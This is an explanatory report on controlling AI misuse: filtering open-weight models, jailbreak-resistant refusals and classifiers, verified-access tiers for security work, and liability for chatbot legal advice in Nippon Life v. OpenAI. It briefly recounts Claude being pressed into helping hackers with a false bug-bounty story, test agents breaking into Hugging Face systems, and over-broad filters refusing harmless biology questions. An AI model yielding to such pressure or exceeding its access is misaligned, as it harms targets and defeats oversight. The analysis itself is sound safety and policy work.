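| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
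| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. Someone who wanted some of the lost ability back could download DeepSeek's model instead. AISI found that the released model matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, which also suggests that it is still good at hacking despite the cuts.

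This was only a partial test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with more training on top, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology anyway. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a small set of specialised documents, while much of the skill of attacking software is understanding software, which is what the company's customers pay for.

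Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what hackers can do, and says its released model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Staying behind closed models keeps the newest abilities out of downloadable models for a while, but it doesn't set a level of hacking ability that is too dangerous to release. If closed models keep improving, open ones may therefore follow without limit.

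### Hosting sites, payment firms and cloud providers

People usually find a model on a website, and the website can remove it. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the deepfake count, points readers to Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people, which followed pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

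The ban may still have worked fairly well. Five thousand is about a seventh of the variants the Oxford researchers counted, although the two counts may not be comparable and some variants surely went elsewhere. A person who badly wants a particular variant will look for it on several sites, but someone who came across the idea while browsing might not bother, and casual users are more likely to be amateurs.

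Payment firms are better placed than any one website to act as gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. A few companies handle most card payments, so a site that one of them drops may struggle to find another payment firm. But these firms have no power over people who share files for free. They can also push a site to remove legal material along with abusive material, and the people affected have little chance to appeal.

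Cloud companies matter for the largest models, since hardly anyone has the hardware to run them at home. They know who pays for the machines and can suspend a customer after a complaint. But they usually can't see what a customer's model is writing without inspecting private data that businesses pay them to protect. They also can't cut off someone whose model runs on a home computer.

### Licences and the EU's rules for open models

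A release licence can forbid harmful uses, but like the threat of damages, it works on a company with a name and assets and hardly at all on an anonymous amateur. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbade using the model to harass people, but people still made thousands of deepfake variants with it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 also came with a restrictive licence, but a criminal who breaks into computers will not worry about breaching a contract.

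The EU AI Act puts the duty on the model's maker. It exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that only very large models reach. Makers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

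Someone who alters a downloaded model usually takes on none of a provider's legal duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original maker therefore has to deal with foreseeable tampering before it publishes the weights, because it can't do anything about the copies afterwards.

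### The case for open weights

Open-weight models do a great deal of good. AISI notes that people can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and keep using them without worrying that the maker will change or withdraw them. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal.

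Downloadable models benefit laypeople in situations that safeguards for professionals don't cover. Someone can ask a model on her own computer about an embarrassing symptom without sending her records to a company that health privacy law usually doesn't bind. But no company can correct her copy if it turns out to give dangerous advice, and she may be running a small model that makes more mistakes than a hosted one.

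Moonshot argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This is plausible, since many small organisations can't join schemes for vetted researchers. Nobody has measured whether defenders or attackers gain more, and the answer probably varies by field. A model can help defenders repair software, but having a generator doesn't comparably help a woman whose face appears in a deepfake variant of it.

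Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an American or European ban on releasing weights would mainly stop local developers, and it would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The known hacking cases give little support for a ban, because the amateurs in them mostly used hosted models. That argument would weaken if stricter rules on hosted models pushed people towards downloads, and without logs from downloaded models, the shift could go unnoticed for some time.

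A requirement for outside testing before release would be much less burdensome than a ban. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. AISI published its results almost five weeks later, on 8 December. If the results had been alarming, Moonshot could have restricted its own service, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

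## How do AI companies control users who hold no licence?

AI companies control unlicensed users mainly by limiting what their models will do for anyone. A hosted service usually doesn't know whether a user is a surgeon or a plumber, so both get the same refusals and filters. These controls mostly target deliberate attacks. They are strict on hacking and dangerous biology but barely restrict a layperson who wants legal or medical advice. Since early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed some limits for security workers who pass a check, which creates a distinction between professionals and amateurs that the law never made in computer security.

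### Refusals and filters

Every hosted service has a usage policy. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids, among other things, breaking into other people's systems, developing weapons and making non-consensual intimate images. Such a policy by itself deters criminals about as little as the licence on a downloaded model does, but it gives the company grounds to monitor accounts and close them.

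The first real obstacle is that companies train the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers try to persuade the model to comply over several messages, changing tactics as it answers. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. This standard is demanding but fair, because real users can also keep trying. If a model refused 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted better than its earlier models while refusing fewer harmless requests.

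Companies add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and can block either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that Anthropic tried on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. A first stage that used little compute passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a more thorough second stage, and the system refused 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower. Testers found no "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer a whole class of forbidden questions.

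An average like that can hide a high error rate for particular users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters, which blocked many requests about security, biology and chemistry or passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The company said that more than 95 percent of sessions never fell back to Opus, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), but the article's reporter set off the filter with basic questions about cancer. In a small independent test, seconds0 put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43 of them (36 percent), including every question on high-school biology but none on mathematics or philosophy. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters lowered the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

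Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the filter therefore usually reaches only harmless material. The company says this happened when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic retrained the filter anyway, and it now blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding.

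Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that narrowing the biology filter in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly go through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists are worse off than patients.

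An amateur doesn't have to invent a jailbreak, just as script kiddies didn't have to write their own tools. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes account of this by giving a technique a higher score, other things being equal, if it is already public or takes little skill at prompting.

### Monitoring, bans and reports

A single blocked request is poor grounds for closing an account, because attackers are rare. Suppose one security request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99 percent of attackers' requests and 1 percent of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from other users. A company that banned people after one block would ban about 100 innocent customers for each attacker.

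Watching an account over time gives better evidence, since attackers tend to repeat a request in different words. Companies can also respond more mildly than with a ban. For example, OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Monitoring still misses a lot. A handful of policy blocks did not stop the man in Addis Ababa. Anthropic has banned users for malicious hacking, so it finds some attackers, but the bans don't show what share it finds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish how many of its bans are mistakes, though OpenAI lets users appeal. A banned user can often come back with a new email address, unless the company checks the identity of new users.

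Reports to the authorities cover a narrower range of misuse. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police, and OpenAI does so. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't mention routine reports of hacking or fraud. In June Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. This is useful for spotting a campaign but doesn't necessarily identify individual users to the police. No accuracy figures seem to exist for either kind of report.

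### Advice that requires a licence

In the autumn of 2025, many ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI's policy prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, the rule would have required a tenant to involve a lawyer if she asked ChatGPT whether her landlord could keep her deposit.

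Some users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. It didn't, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported at the time. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients the same in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, and described the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also treats the clause as a way of shifting responsibility to users. (Whether it could count for or against the company in court is a separate question.)

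To enforce the rule, OpenAI would have had to refuse most personal questions about law and health, or confirm that a professional stood behind each one. Either would have shut out people who use a chatbot because they can't get a professional's help. So the rule placed heavy requirements on users, but the product did not check whether they met them.

The current policy is more realistic. Since 20 November 2026 the clause has applied to people who build or offer AI tools that give other people tailored advice of this kind. The tenant can now ask about her own deposit without breaking the rules, but someone who sets up a tenants' advice bot for the public must involve a lawyer. OpenAI also forbids saying or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The company's changelog describes several other changes to the policy but not the change to this clause.

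Another clause forbids automating high-stakes actions, including "submissions", in law, medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. A self-represented litigant would probably breach it if their AI agent drafted and filed a motion that nobody had read. But the reviewer doesn't need a licence, and a litigant who skims the motion and misses invented cases has arguably reviewed it.

AI companies now let their products advise laypeople more freely. OpenAI has opened a health section, and Anthropic's August update let Fable 5 interpret lab results for anyone. Neither company asks whether the user is a doctor, which is probably the right choice for health questions. Many of these users would otherwise use a search engine, and a filter can't easily identify which of them would be better off doing so.

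### Checking who is asking

Security work poses a different problem, because legitimate testers and criminals can make the same request. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs the same attack code as a thief. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A filter that checks only the text of a request can't determine who sent it or whether they are authorized.

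Users can claim that their work is legitimate even when it isn't. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) recounts that a group of hackers told Claude they were working on a bug bounty. Claude refused at first, but they kept pressing until it helped them. Anthropic later found the activity and banned the accounts. The hackers lost nothing by lying, because nobody had checked their claim and they had not put their names to it.

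Under *verified access*, a company opens restricted abilities only to users whose identity or profession it has confirmed. OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October.

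| Tier | Who can apply | What the company looks at | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | Malware analysis, sorting and confirming flaws, testing fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same, in a separate approval | Authorised attacks on systems, specialised hacking models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
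| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation or evidence of past testing, security controls | Mock attacks, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

Individuals who apply to OpenAI must show government identification and protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. Approval removes only some limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyone below the Red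 tier.

The lowest tiers check who someone is more than what they can do. Anthropic's listed requirements for an individual who wants Defense Access are an identity check and a description of the work, with no certificate or work history. A self-taught amateur with a passport might therefore get access. The identity check still offers some protection, because the applicant is no longer anonymous. If they attack someone, the company knows whose account to close, and the police can find out whom to look for. They also can't return as easily under a new email address.

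The Red Team tier is much closer to a professional licence. An in-house team has to show that its organisation has a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It also needs testers with recognised certificates, public evidence of their work or a redacted test report. But a medical board normally has to give a doctor notice and a hearing before it takes a licence away, while Anthropic can withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion". Losing access is also less serious than losing a licence, because a tester can go on working with other tools or apply to OpenAI.

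Credentials can't guarantee honesty. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bug bounties, a record that might impress a reviewer. Neither company seems to have published how often verified users misuse their access, so verified users can't yet be compared with unverified ones.

### What verification costs

Independent researchers lose the most because neither company lets individuals, however skilled, apply for the tiers that permit full mock attacks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply to Anthropic's Red Team tier, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and recent evidence of client work. Applicants Anthropic turns down can still use its ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws, and can reapply after seven days.

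The barriers are higher in poorer countries, where a paid plan, a certificate and a hardware security key take a larger share of a researcher's income. Some applicants also face an obstacle they can't remove, because Anthropic considers the laws of the country an organisation works in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, according to its October guidance. That is a reasonable worry about a firm under an authoritarian government, but honest defenders in that country need protection too. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about a dozen partners, mostly large American companies, and had reached 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June, which left most countries without access.

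Not checking identity can also shut people out. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, including Americans. General access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. With users' passports on file, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it could also have excluded foreigners far more easily, and for much longer, without American customers noticing.

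Joining Anthropic's programme also carries privacy risks. Members must normally let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and staff may review conversations that the software flags. Those conversations can contain details of unfixed security flaws, so researchers have to trust the company with these as well as their passports. A thief who stole the records could learn how to break into other people's systems without jailbreaking a model. Anthropic makes exceptions for some large customers and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control, but individuals have less bargaining power.

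Criminals can also steal or buy a credential. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, members of a Discord group got into the restricted Mythos model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. The hardware passkeys are meant to address this problem, because a thief can't copy them like passwords. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived access keys, which the French-speaking activist had shown to be worth stealing. OpenAI requires services that resell direct access to its models to get approval first. Both companies also forbid members to pass on their access, but none of these measures stops an approved employee from running a friend's request.

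Users can at least plan around restrictions they know about. In June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had withdrawn a policy that covertly limited how well Fable 5 worked for AI research. A researcher who gets a refusal can apply for access or switch models, but one who isn't told that an answer was weakened may assume it is the best the model can do and draw the wrong conclusion.

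### Withholding a model from everyone

If a company trusts neither its filters nor its ability to sort users, it can withhold the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson reports a six-week delay for the company's latest model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

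Filters can delay a release because their mistakes do more harm as models improve. If one dangerous request in 100 gets through, a stronger model can turn it into a working attack on a better-defended target. Anthropic could have made the filters stricter, as it did with Fable 5, but then many more students and programmers would have found the model useless for ordinary work.

The advantage of the pause on general release over every other control here is that it doesn't depend on telling an amateur from a professional or an honest request from a lie, so users can't get around it by lying. It still leaves room for a company to supply vetted customers and to use the model itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model, known as "Model 2", that its own staff were already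 using heavily.

The delay is also one company's voluntary decision, although Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to pace frontier AI more widely. People who already use Fable or a rival's model can keep using it, and a downloadable model may catch up within months. Because Amodei left room for a longer delay, small defenders who don't qualify for special access can't be sure how long they will wait.

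## Can AI companies be held liable for advice that only professionals may give?

Courts have not yet decided whether an AI company breaks the law when its chatbot gives advice that only a lawyer or a doctor may give. One of the first cases to raise the question, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, was still pending in October 2026. Several state legislatures have taken up the narrower question of whether a chatbot may pose as a professional. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, which can apply whether or not the chatbot needed a licence.

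### How a settled claim led to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In 2019 Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits under her employer's policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, saying she had carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued and, represented by lawyers, settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the judge dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring the same claims again.

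A year later she asked one of her lawyers about reopening it, and he told her she couldn't. The following account comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court that March, so it gives only one side. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, meaning manipulating her into doubting herself. ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers, asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement, and about two weeks later filed a motion it had drafted.

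The judge turned her down in February 2025, writing that her second thoughts were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She filed 21 more motions in that case, along with a subpoena and eight notices and statements. She had also begun a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to it. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers in the second case, and had repeatedly asked the judge to accept disputed facts as established. In one of those requests she cited *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist. When Nippon asked about the case, ChatGPT produced a summary of it.

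Nippon sued OpenAI but not Dela Torre, as the lawyers Forrest and Caravello note in the podcast *Containment and Counsel*. Kraakman's point about people who can't pay suggests a reason. According to Nippon, Dela Torre describes herself as impoverished, and she could hardly repay the roughly $300,000 that Nippon says she has cost it. Nippon wants that sum from OpenAI, plus $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants orders to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois. The order against practising law could matter far more than the money, because if it covered drafting and tailored advice, ChatGPT might no longer provide either to any self-represented litigant in the state.

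The complaint contains three claims. For *tortious interference with a contract*, Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally got Dela Torre to break it. Nippon's own dates weaken this claim, because Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to reopen the case and did not turn to ChatGPT for legal help until about 7 January. Nippon also accuses OpenAI of aiding an *abuse of process*, which means using court procedure for an improper purpose, in this case revenge. ChatGPT's contribution is easier to see here, because Dela Torre, who has injured hands and no legal training, could hardly have filed so much without it. The third claim is the *unauthorized practice of law*, which means doing work reserved for lawyers on someone else's behalf without a licence.

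### OpenAI's defence and Nippon's reply

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself using ChatGPT, and that the judge in her own cases should deal with any bad arguments. It also argued that a program that predicts the next word can't have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse claims require.

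In the same filing, OpenAI called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of trying to benefit from two conflicting claims, that ChatGPT is good enough to help litigants and that it is too simple to give legal advice. The claims aren't strictly contradictory, because a tool can be useful without knowing anything, as a legal textbook is.

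Nippon replied that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant, and that a company is responsible for its tools. According to Kalish, Nippon argues that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cited OpenAI's own account of a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which is hard to reconcile with calling ChatGPT a mere word predictor. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough, and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

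Nippon is right to focus on the company, but the monitoring argument proves little. Software that scans chats for abuse doesn't give anyone at OpenAI knowledge of a particular insurance settlement. If it did, the company would legally know about every contract anyone had pasted into ChatGPT.

Both sides also rely on OpenAI's rules for users. OpenAI points out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon replies that OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, months after Dela Torre's first filings, and treats the delay as complicity. A warning can therefore protect a company but also help show that it knew of the risk.

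The motion to dismiss was on hold in the summer while the court considered reassigning the case, according to Forrest and Caravello. On 9 October, Kalish described the case as still pending.

### Why Nippon's choice of statute matters

Illinois has two laws against unlicensed legal practice. Nippon relied on the Illinois General Assembly's *Attorney Act*, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. The other law, from 1917, seems to fit a company better because it forbids corporations to practise law or give legal advice. Its maximum fine is the same in Justia's *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (2005) and FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 705. Courts § 220/3. Penalty* (2025).

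| | Attorney Act | Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any "person" without a licence | Corporations, and staff who take part |
| Penalty | Contempt of court, up to $5,000 | Fine of up to $500 |
| Damages | Actual damages | None mentioned |
| Relevant exemptions | People representing themselves | Non-profits, "mercantile" businesses, groups that help people without means |

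Nippon had good reasons to avoid the 1917 law, which Kalish calls the obvious fit. A $500 fine would not pay its legal bills. The law's exemptions might also have protected both defendants, because the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit and OpenAI Group could argue that selling subscriptions makes it a mercantile business.

Choosing the Attorney Act leads to an argument about the word "person". In an article on the Thomson Reuters website, one legal specialist reasons that AI can't commit unauthorized practice because it is not a person. Another replies that the corporation behind the AI is legally a person. The second view seems better, since Illinois law generally lets "person" include a corporation. The licensing rules have also been used against an organisation before. In 1933 the Chicago Bar Association asked the Illinois Supreme Court to punish a non-profit motorists' association for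 contempt because it had practised law without a licence, as Chief Justice Orr recounts in *People ex rel. Chicago Bar Association vs. Motorists Association of Illinois*.

But a motorists' association gives advice through people. The judge in Chicago would have to go further and hold that a company practises law when its software produces the advice and no employee reads it. The judge could also avoid the question, for instance by deciding that the Act compensates the clients of unlicensed advisers and not the clients' opponents.

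### Is a chatbot more like a book, a friend or a firm?

Dela Torre had a right to represent herself, but no right to have an unlicensed friend act as her lawyer. Illinois is strict about this. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, a layperson may fill in and file company forms from the Secretary of State, but anyone who advises the layperson on filling them in is assisting in unauthorized practice. Kalish writes that the case would be open-and-shut if a friend had given Dela Torre the help that ChatGPT gave her.

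Books of legal advice can be published without a law licence. In 1967 New York's highest court held that Norman Dacey had not practised law by publishing *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of forms and instructions. Software has been harder to classify. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, was unauthorized practice. Within months the state legislature changed the law to allow such programs if they carry a clear disclaimer.

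Like a book, ChatGPT is not a person who could hold a licence. Unlike a book, it responded to the specific letter Dela Torre had received, as a friend might. And the company behind it, like a law firm, charges customers and has the assets to pay for mistakes.

Which comparison should apply depends on what the licensing laws are for. In *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court said the limit on who may represent others in court protects the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That purpose applies to any tailored advice that a layperson is likely to follow, whatever produces it. But Kalish also writes that lawyers began to face competition from corporations in the late nineteenth century. To the extent that the laws exist to protect lawyers' income, there is less reason to extend them to software.

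A ban on unlicensed practice is a poor way to improve advice because it applies regardless of the advice's quality. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells one tenant that her landlord must return her deposit, and tells another to cite a case that doesn't exist. If the first answer counts as practising law, it is just as illegal as the second. Liability under such a rule would give a company a reason to stop answering legal questions, but not to answer them more accurately.

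The law of defective products might suit the problem better. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the Nippon case as a failure of design rather than accuracy, and calls for AI systems to have a built-in boundary between legal information and legal practice. Like the licensing rule, that boundary would block good advice along with bad. A standard of reasonable care would be more useful. A court applying it could ask whether a careful company would let its chatbot tell a user that her lawyer was manipulating her without also telling her that he was probably right about the law.

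Under ordinary professional rules, Dela Torre would be the one to bring such a claim, because a lawyer who gives careless advice is usually liable to the client and only rarely to the client's opponent. Nippon is therefore seeking a remedy that it might not have got from a bad lawyer, although a judge could have ordered a lawyer who filed so many baseless motions to pay Nippon's costs.

### Laws against chatbots that pose as professionals

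A New York bill, S7263, shows how far lawmakers can narrow such a rule. The version introduced in April 2025 would have barred companies from letting a chatbot give any "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The ban covered law, medicine, dentistry, psychology and social work, among other professions. People harmed by the advice could have sued for damages. The law firm Dechert notes that telling users they were talking to an AI would not have protected the company.

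*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary, objected that the bill reached far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ends. The sponsors amended it on 26 May 2026. Forrest and Caravello explain that the new version forbids companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that could be a crime if a human did it, and requires a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. Only the state attorney general could enforce it, so a company in Nippon's position could not sue under it. The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and it will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it first.

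Other states already have narrower laws, mostly about health.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, original | Substantive professional advice from a chatbot | People who were harmed | Replaced in May 2026 |
| New York S7263A | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional | Attorney general | In committee since June 2026 |
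| California AB 489 | Wording or design implying that health advice from an AI comes from a licensed person | Health licensing boards | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois HB1806 | Therapy by AI without a licensed professional | State licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada AB406 | Claims that an AI can provide professional mental health care | State health authorities, with fines of up to $15,000 | In force since July 2025 |

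Under California's law, a company can't call its product an "AI doctor" if the name would make people think a licensed doctor was involved, but its chatbot can still discuss chest pain. Illinois goes further on therapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork and other support, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and nobody may offer the public therapy by AI alone. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A company that makes a general chatbot and never mentions therapy might try to use that exemption, much as it avoids medical device law by disclaiming medical use.

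A rule against impersonation would probably not have helped Nippon. Dela Torre told the court that she regarded ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers, so she doesn't seem to have mistaken it for a lawyer. The man who ate bromide probably also knew he was using a chatbot. Such rules protect people who would trust a chatbot because it claimed a false credential, but do little for those who would trust it anyway.

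### The attorneys general's lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They say the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, including by giving dangerous medical advice. The complaints also cover delusions, suicide and violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states are using a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

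Consumer protection law lets the states avoid the puzzle about books, friends and firms, because they can try to prove that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, without proving that a chatbot practises medicine. "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice," said Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general. A state can also sue on behalf of people who never learned that the advice was bad, who are the least likely to bring a case themselves. The states' case is weakest on whether the company's marketing caused the injury, since OpenAI will presumably point to its warnings, and many people would ask about their symptoms whatever the advertising said.

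OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. This reply addresses the allegations about children better than the one about medical advice, which also concerns adults.

Scott Winters, the former pastor who blames ChatGPT for his late treatment, raises the licensing question more directly by accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Unlike Nippon, he used ChatGPT himself, and if his account is true, he is the kind of person medical licensing exists to protect.

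### Free speech and platform immunity

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat speech by professionals as a separate category with weaker protection, though it let states regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Whether giving advice counts as speech or conduct is disputed. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train people who are not lawyers to advise neighbours who were being sued over debts. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that the state's licensing law restricted these advisers' speech, but that the law had to pass only an intermediate test, not the strictest one.

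Those cases were about human speakers. In a May 2025 ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Even if it is, laws against false credentials should be fairly safe from legal challenge, because states may ban misleading commercial claims. The original New York bill would have been more open to challenge, since it also restricted accurate advice.

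Platform immunity looks like a weaker defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum when a user recommends eating bromide. A chatbot composes its own answer, so the company would have to argue that the words came from the user or from whoever wrote the training text. That argument might work when the chatbot quotes a website at length, but it is hard to make when the chatbot writes a new legal motion.

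### Who would lose the advice?

The main objection to liability is that it would take help away from people who can't afford a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. KFF's polling showed that cost also leads some people to ask AI about their health. Forrest and Caravello add that a chatbot can help people in their own language if they don't know enough English to understand a lease or a court notice.

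An AI company has much less to gain from answering a legal question than the user does. A tenant who recovers a $1,500 deposit keeps all of it, while the company earns a small part of a subscription fee, or nothing if the tenant is on the free plan. If one answer in a million led to a $300,000 claim, the expected cost would be 30 cents an answer, which might make refusal the sensible business choice. Large companies could insure against such claims more easily than a charity that runs a tenants' advice bot.

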